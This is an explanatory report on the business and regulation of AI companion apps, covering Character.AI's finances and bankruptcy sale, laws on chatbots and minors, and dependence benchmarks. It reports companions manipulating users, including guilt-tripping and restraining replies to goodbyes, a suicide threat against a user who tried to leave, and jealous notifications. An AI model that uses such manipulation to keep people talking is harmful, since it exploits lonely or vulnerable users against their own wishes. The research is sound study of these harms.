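A language model has to generate every reply, so a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. Costs therefore matter more for these apps than for a social network, which spends almost nothing to show someone another post.

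Suppose that each reply costs the company a fifth of a cent. If a subscriber pays $10 a month and receives n replies, the company keeps

10 − 0.002n dollars

The company keeps $8 from a subscriber who receives 1,000 replies and nothing from one who receives 5,000. The most profitable subscriber is therefore someone who is fond of the companion, talks to it a little each day and never cancels.

Free users who see advertisements are different because each reply can bring in revenue. If a reply costs 0.2 cents to generate and earns 0.3 cents from advertising, the company makes 0.1 cents on it and profits more the longer someone talks. If advertising earns only 0.1 cents, the company loses 0.1 cents per reply and loses the most on its heaviest users.

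In-app purchases reward a company for making people want something and then charging for it. Subscriptions can be sold the same way. Replika showed some users blurred lingerie pictures shortly before offering them a paid subscription.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Users often tell a companion app that they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and in more than 50% of the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the app a chance to respond first.

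The researchers tested how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers read 200 replies from each app and labelled those they considered emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
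| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose as well as profit. Its score shows that a companion can let people leave politely. Advertising does not explain the differences among the other five, since Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of them.

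The replies labeled "manipulative" varied widely. The most common kind, about a third of them, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. About 13% described holding the user back, for example by grabbing their arm. Others pleaded, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or ignored the goodbye.

All these replies came from new conversations, so they don't show how a companion responds to someone who has used it for two years. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also chose at random from popular characters, so some of the difference between apps may come from the kinds of character users like rather than from anything the companies did.

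### What the replies do to people

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app that ended with one of these replies, with the neutral one reworded. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, and the table's last column shows their average rating on a 100-point scale.

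| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Wish to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hinting: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraining: "No, you're not going" | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protesting: "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
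| Pleading: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues say the replies increased engagement "by up to 14×". The multiple is large because so few people wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

Curiosity seemed to explain why the hint worked, and anger was linked to extra messages, though not extra time, after all five replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The evidence about emotions is weaker because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the emotions.

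The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had responded to a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One answered Jessie's pleas with "You take care of yourself too". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave.

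The hint also worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not need an established bond. Nobody has tested it on people with months of attachment, for whom guilt might matter more. An extra 80 seconds is also far from dependence, and the setting was artificial because the researchers told participants to say goodbye.

The final column shows that pleading and restraint made people want to quit, so a company that cares about subscriptions has a reason to remove them. The hint kept people longest and did not make them want to quit any more than a neutral reply did. A company comparing versions of its app could easily end up choosing the hint, even if it watched cancellations closely.

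### Companions that resist a breakup

A relationship is harder to leave than a conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studies how companions hold on to users, based on interviews with 16 young adults and chats that 13 of them shared. The participants are probably the same people as in the researchers' work on how AI romances develop, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

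In the worst case, a 21-year-old woman's companion on Character.AI insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she said she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

Gentler appeals could also make people hesitate to leave. One woman no longer needed her Replika companion after her exams. When she told it she was leaving, its farewell made her wonder whether to delete the app. When she logged in several years later to find chats for the study, it said it had missed her.

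Other companions acted as if they needed care from their users. When a 24-year-old man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the companion's stated feelings. A woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she swore that she did.

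One participant's app, BIMOBIMO, allowed a limited number of free messages a day. When she and her AI boyfriend quarrelled, he would block her, and she would quickly use up her messages trying to win him back. Then, she said, "you have to pay for more."

### Did anyone design this behaviour?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. But their interviews and chats cannot show why the companions wrote what they did. The company may have instructed the model to keep people talking. The model may have learned to plead from fiction, where lovers seldom part with a simple goodbye. Or the company may have tested several versions and kept the one that held users longest, without anyone deciding that it should use guilt.

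The suicide threat probably came largely from fiction. Another user had created the character and based it on someone with a mental illness in a book, and a model continuing such a story may well produce a threat. The worried companion on ChatGPT shows that a general-purpose assistant can also sound needy. Training on people's preferences can make a model warmer than its makers intended, and might make it clingy in a similar way.

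Some features do need a designer, though, including limits on free messages, charges for more, and notifications to people who have closed the app. One woman received notifications from her companion while she was visiting her human boyfriend, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" The model may have generated those words, but somebody at the company decided that companions should message people who were not using the app.

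De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's perfect score as a sign that a company's intentions affect how its app behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish may also use a different model or attract different conversations. A better test would compare a companion app with its underlying model. Character.AI says it has switched to adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, so researchers could give the original model the same character descriptions and goodbyes as the app. If its replies contained pleas to stay as often as the app's did, the habit probably came from the original training or the characters, whereas fewer pleas would make something the company added the likelier cause.

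Internal records could show more, including which versions a company tested, how it measured success, and whether anyone objected. But a company can count manipulative farewells without knowing where they came from, and if it then leaves them in place, it has chosen to keep them.

### OpenAI's adult mode and xAI's Ani

In August 2025 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to name a decision that was good for the world but not for winning. He replied that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. A few weeks earlier, xAI had released its cartoon companion Ani.

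In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who verified their age. He described this as treating adults like adults and said it would begin that December, but OpenAI missed the date. The company's wellbeing advisers warned that erotic chat could encourage unhealthy dependence and that minors might access it. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely.

The episode shows that sexual chat is commercially attractive, but that a company can have stronger reasons to avoid it. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT to businesses and schools, and was already facing lawsuits over users' deaths. An erotic mode would have made each mistake in estimating a user's age more serious. A company that sold only companionship would have depended more on the income and had fewer other customers to offend.

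OpenAI has shelved erotica "indefinitely", but it still has an interest in users' attachment. When people protested at losing GPT-4o in 2025, the company brought it back for paying users. OpenAI could also return to erotica if age checks improve or a rival gains many subscribers through sexual chat.

xAI made the opposite choice. Ani was a selling point for Grok, and the app gave her an affection score that rose as users talked to her in ways she liked. Higher scores unlocked more sexual behaviour. This combined two of the incentives described above, because users had a reason to keep talking and something to look forward to.

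A 19-year-old man in Chen and Hiniker's study had a romance with a companion on Grok. He told the companion he felt a bit down, and after they talked, he said its words had helped. It then asked him to describe the feeling further and offered to "sweet-talk" him, adding, "I've got all the time for you." The relationship still ended within three months, so encouraging a user to keep talking does not always keep them for long.

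### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. 404 Media reported on the declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats the main figures from that report. The advertising figure comes from Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

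| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | About $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Subscriptions, at their peak | $2.8 million |
| Advertising, after 13 months of growth | $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |
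| Loss, August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

Based on about 20 million monthly users, the company spent roughly 50 cents per user per month on computing in 2025 and took in about 27 cents per user in its best month. These figures come from different dates, and the user count is from a 2026 statement by the Pennsylvania governor's office.

The number of users is also uncertain. State officials referred to 12 million users, according to *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (Rijo, 2026). That figure would raise the cost per user to 83 cents and the highest income per user to 44 cents. With either user count, the company spent almost $1.90 on computing in 2025 for every dollar it could earn in its best month.

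Few users paid. If subscribers paid about $10 a month, the peak monthly subscription revenue of $2.8 million would represent 280,000 people, or 1.4% of 20 million users. In mid-2025 the company began showing ads to earn money from the rest. Monthly ad revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million, close to the subscription peak. The company added in-app purchases in early 2026.

Adams wrote that the company had also cut costs by moving to cheaper computer chips, reducing its staff and adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. These measures roughly halved the computing bill between 2024 and 2026. But users can experience a new model as the loss of a companion, so the savings may have damaged what people were paying for. 404 Media had criticised changes to the product before the bankruptcy.

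Character.ai blamed legal costs for part of its troubles. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without them. In 2026, computing and salaries alone came to about $9.5 million a month, $4.2 million more than the company earned in its best month.

### The sale of the company and its chats

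Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Smirks and Pangs has since won the bankruptcy auction for its app and ongoing business with a bid that includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The whole bid, which includes other forms of payment, is worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Disney is separately paying $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

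Neither deal is final until the court approves it, at a hearing due to start on 7 December. The company hopes to complete both by about the end of the month. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

The bidder Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose its $10 million offer to open the bidding. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer was revealed to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

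The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia object to the transfer of Character.AI users' chats (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The planned sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). Oregon's attorney general said that the buyer could resell the chats and would not have to delete them at a user's request. The officials also accuse the company of breaking a promise never to sell users' data, according to the headline of Constantin (2026), *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

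Character.AI replies that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the chats move with the app so that people can keep using it. The transfer excludes the accounts of users under 18, which answers part of the objection, but it would presumably still include the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but a court order requiring those standards would protect users more.

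The cash price comes to about $1.18 per American account. Since that price also covered the brand, the apps and the AI models, the buyer valued the accounts at less than that. A user's confessions to a companion could do that person great harm if they became public, even if they were worth very little to a buyer.

### How strong is the commercial pull?

Character.AI failed commercially even though millions of people talked to its characters. Few would pay, and advertising did not cover the cost of the free conversations. This weakens the claim that companies build companions because emotional attachment is a sure way to profit.

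The company introduced advertising and in-app purchases while it was losing money, and both gave it new reasons to keep people talking or wanting more. A struggling company may push its users harder than a comfortable one, so the losses don't show that the commercial pressure on users was weak.

Cheaper computing could also change the result, and a business that failed at 2025 prices might survive at 2028 prices. If Character.AI's computing bill had halved again, to $3.5 million a month, computing and salaries together would have cost $6 million, not far above its best month's revenue. But the company barred minors from open-ended chat in late 2025, so some of the earlier fall in the bill may have come from lower use, and another halving might not have been easy.

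At least one competitor claims to earn more. Chai AI (2026) announced in July that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which projects current regular income over a year. That is about $8.3 million a month, well above Character.AI's peak. The figure comes from the company's press release and does not show whether Chai makes a profit.

In the goodbye tests, Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any, so a company may be able to earn a good income without pleading with people to stay. The comparison is loose, because the tests took place about a year before the announcement and reached Chai's characters through an automated connection rather than the ordinary app.

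The largest AI companies do not need companionship to cover its own costs. Koebler argues that Character.AI's costs were typical of the industry, and that its larger rivals survive because they can raise more money or, like Google and Meta, draw on advertising income from other products. A user's attachment can be valuable to these companies even if nobody pays for a companion. Someone who has spent months telling ChatGPT about her divorce would have to start again with a competitor's assistant, so she has a reason to keep her subscription even when a better or cheaper assistant appears.

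## What protections have governments and companies tried?

Most new laws on AI companions protect children or people in crisis, and some of the strictest do not take effect until 2027. Adults rely largely on companies' voluntary changes. Researchers have tested few of those changes to see whether they reduce emotional dependence.

### Which rules are in force

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 American states in 2026. Sixteen had become law by the end of July. LaCasse counts 12 states with consumer chatbot laws by July, probably using a narrower definition. A White House executive order discouraged states from regulating AI but exempted child safety. JCOTS says this led several states to concentrate on minors.

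The table groups the main measures by whether they address what a chatbot writes, how a company designs it, who may use it, or what the company is accountable for.

| Measure | Acts mainly on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Content (crisis protocols) | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Content, and the right to sue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's law on minors | Design and age checks | Signed October 2026, starts 1 January 2027 |
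| California's SB 1119 | Design and audits, for children | Signed September 2026, rules on companions' behaviour start July 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Design | In force since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Design | In force since February 2025 |
| US GUARD Act | Access | Proposed |
| Italy's fine on Replika's owner | Access and privacy | €5 million, 2025 |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Accountability | Opened September 2025 |

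### Crisis protocols and sexual content

New York's 2025 law requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. California's SB 243 requires a similar protocol and bars companions from producing sexually explicit material for users the company knows are minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that SB 1119 adds a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and the company supported the law.

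Companion apps in particular needed better protocols. JCOTS cites a 2025 study in which researchers simulated teenagers' health crises, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault, on 15 companion products and 10 general-purpose assistants. The assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the companions. The assistants named a specific source of help in 73% of cases and the companions in 11%.

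Referring someone to help does not guarantee that they get it, and OpenAI says Raine received many referrals. An alert to a parent reaches someone who can act, but it could also endanger a teenager if the parent is causing the distress.

In the United States, content rules can also conflict with free speech. JCOTS notes that the First Amendment protects the right to listen as well as to speak, and that courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. If it does, a law that restricts it because of its message must usually serve a compelling public interest and go no further than necessary. Preventing suicide is clearly such an interest, but a ban on a chatbot telling a lonely adult "I love you" would be much harder to defend.

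### Manipulation and claimed feelings

New York's law on AI companions for minors lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. A companion may not suggest to a child that it is a real person or that it has emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It also may not use flattery or encourage secrecy. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law also prohibits building emotional dependency, with penalties of up to $25,000.

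Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told ABC News that the categories are broad and leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a 12-year-old, "Great question! I think the second book is better," is giving a compliment and an opinion. Lawmakers were presumably not concerned about replies like this, but developers may have to wait for the state's attorney general or a court to say where the limit is.

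The EU's ban covers adults too, but a company breaks it only if the AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

A companion that delays a goodbye with "before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably not meet those conditions, because an extra minute of chat is hardly significant harm. One that talked someone out of taking essential medication would come much closer to meeting them. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it does not mention loneliness.

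China's rules address dependence directly. A draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene in cases of extreme distress or addiction. It would also have barred companies from obstructing users who wanted to leave. When the final rules took effect, large companies withdrew their companion apps, so a vague duty to prevent dependence can lead companies to close a service instead of redesigning it.

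### Age checks

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban minors from AI companions and require everyone else to create an account and verify their age. JCOTS still listed it as "introduced" in August 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The House of Representatives passed a milder package in June that would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with Senate bills leave its future unclear. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

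Congress could also weaken existing protections. A separate Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The main objection to age checks is that companies can't exclude minors without also checking adults. JCOTS warns that such checks can mean collecting more data about minors, and that many are easy to get around. For companion apps, the resulting record could link a user's legal name to what they have said about their sex life or health. New York has tried to reduce this risk. LaCasse reports that companies there must offer several ways to prove age, including at least one that doesn't require government ID, and must delete the age data afterwards.

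In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The ruling helps states that want to require age checks for erotic chat, but it does not settle whether they can do the same for a companion that only offers friendship.

Some critics would leave more to families. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that age verification and blanket bans have already proved ineffective for social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects even to some rules about parental control. The title of Mullin (2026) sums up the group's case against one federal bill: *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting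 Model On Every Family*.

Privacy law can also give companies a reason to check users' ages. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's owner, €5 million. It found that Luka lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective way to keep children out. The fine did not concern emotional dependence.

### Audits, reports and the right to sue

SB 243 lets people sue if they can show that a company's failure to comply injured them, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. SB 1119 adds independent audits and annual assessments of risks to children, which companies must publish. Unlike most lawsuits, an audit can reveal a dangerous design before it hurts anyone.

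SB 243 was originally stricter. CalMatters (2025) reports that a technology industry group dropped its opposition after lawmakers changed the bill, while child safety advocates who had supported it turned against it. JCOTS notes that the changes included exemptions for smart speakers and video games. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt.

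Enforcement is the weakest part of these protections. JCOTS says that attorneys general have few resources for this work and that no technical agency exists to clarify phrases such as "reasonable efforts". Its August 2026 list of lawsuits and investigations includes none brought under New York's or California's companion law. States have instead relied on older laws, such as those against deceptive business practices and unlicensed medicine.

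The Federal Trade Commission ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they test AI companions for safety and limit harm to children. In this inquiry, the commission is gathering information and has not accused anyone of breaking the law. JCOTS mentions no findings from the inquiry so far.

Such orders matter because companies may know things about their users that outsiders don't. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes a Harvard case study of Replika. The company's own research found that heavy users were often dealing with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness or divorce. Its executives considered turning Replika into a mental health app but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks of catering to people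 on the edge".

### Virginia's case for regulating design

Virginia's legislature asked JCOTS to study two chatbot bills that had not passed. In its report, JCOTS recommends that new legislation "target design features rather than content". These features include flattery, humanlike self-disclosure, follow-up questions that prolong a chat, and goodbyes that make leaving uncomfortable.

The argument for design rules starts from the finding that people come to harm with all kinds of chatbot. In a British survey of teenagers that JCOTS cites, the most popular "companion" was ChatGPT. A law limited to products marketed as companions would miss most of this use, while a rule about flattery or how chatbots respond to goodbyes could apply to all of them. Design rules are also practical because a company can't predict every harmful sentence its model might write, but it can choose whether to train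 the model to flatter users and whether to have it message people who have closed the app.

JCOTS proposes that chatbots should by default flatter less, avoid humanlike language and refuse romantic or sexual conversation. Adults could create an account to lift these restrictions. Every user would get a break reminder every two hours, a summary of their use after each session and an easy way to leave. A chatbot could be exempted if its maker showed that its safeguards worked, or if its design ruled out long or continuing conversations.

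The distinction between design and content is less clear than the recommendation implies. A chatbot's warmth comes mostly from the words it writes, so a rule against humanlike language is also a rule about content, and companies could challenge it as a restriction on speech. A default that adults can change would be easier to defend than a ban because it restricts them less. But it would reduce privacy, because someone who now chats anonymously would need an account to continue an AI romance.

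JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, but argues for acting anyway because some users have suffered extreme harm and governments waited too long to regulate social media. It also doubts that voluntary measures are enough. Google stops its chatbot from acting as a companion to minors, and Meta lets parents turn off its AI characters, but Common Sense Media still rates both companies' chatbots as high or unacceptable risks. To limit the danger of acting too early, JCOTS would require companies to report data and review it after one year.

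### Design changes for adults

Few of the changes proposed for adults have been through a trial that measured what happened to users.

| Change | What researchers or companies have tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking manner | Attachment and wellbeing over four weeks | Less attachment, no difference in wellbeing |
| Less flattery | Satisfaction with human company | Flattery lowered it |
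| Neutral goodbyes | Extra time spent chatting | People left sooner |
| Steering users towards people | The chatbot's replies | Replies improved, effect on users unknown |
| Break reminders and usage summaries | Announced or proposed | Effect on dependence unknown |
| Help that increases with signs of dependence | Whether software can detect the signs | Detected most of them, effect on users unknown |

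The evidence is strongest for making chatbots less relationship-seeking, because Kirk and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial. But making it the default would have limited effects, because personal conversations in the trial increased reliance more than the chatbot's manner did.

JCOTS cites a 2026 experiment on flattery that assigned 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those who talked to a sycophantic one found later conversations with people more effortful and less satisfying. This supports making chatbots less flattering by default, even for users who never become dependent.

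OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. Two months later, it said it had trained the model to encourage relationships with other people when users seemed to be relying on it too heavily. This may help, since students in the loneliness trials who texted a peer benefited more than those who texted a chatbot. But suggesting that a user call a friend works only if the user has one and follows the advice. OpenAI measured what ChatGPT wrote but did not report whether users contacted anyone.

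### Scoring replies to bids for companionship

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face published INTIMA, a benchmark that compares models' replies to 368 messages inviting a chatbot to act as a companion. A user might write, "You're the only one who gets me." The researchers classed each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neither. All four models tested, including versions of Google's Gemma and Anthropic's Claude, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

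DarkBench, another 2025 benchmark, has 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One of these is user retention, which includes trying to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of the difficult conversations about emotional reliance in its own test, up from 50% for the previous version. The test is private, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the conversations were or whether they would agree with OpenAI about the right reply.

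Benchmarks can quickly show whether an update has made a model more clingy. But a model could score high on maintaining boundaries by coldly turning away someone in distress, so a high score is not necessarily good for users. Nguyen and colleagues add that tests of single replies miss harm that builds up over time. Telling someone once that they can skip a party may be kind, but saying it every weekend could help them withdraw from their friends.

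### Responding to repeated signs of dependence

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that companions respond to patterns across many conversations, and intervene more as warning signs accumulate. A companion might first ask about the user's friends, later suggest a break, and eventually recommend professional help. One of the two Virginia bills, SB 796, would have required large chatbot companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk.

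A made-up example shows why repetition matters. Suppose software mistakenly flags 10% of an ordinary user's conversations and correctly flags 60% of a dependent user's. The table shows each user's chance of triggering a response over ten conversations.

| Rule | Ordinary user | Dependent user |
|---|---|---|
| Respond after any flag | 65% | Almost 100% |
| Respond after four or more flags | 1% | 95% |

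If errors were random, waiting for four flags would spare nearly all ordinary users and still reach most dependent ones. Real errors would be less random, because if the software mistakes one user's jokes for signs of dependence, it will probably do so every week.

Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available models could satisfactorily detect 12 of their 14 signs of dependence in at least one set-up, though examples of some signs came from too few users to be sure the results would generalise. They did not test whether responding to the signs helps anyone. A trial could randomly assign consenting users to graduated help or the ordinary product, then compare how dependent the two groups are and how much time they spend with other people after several months. Users would have to let software analyse their most private conversations, which might make some stop confiding in the companion.
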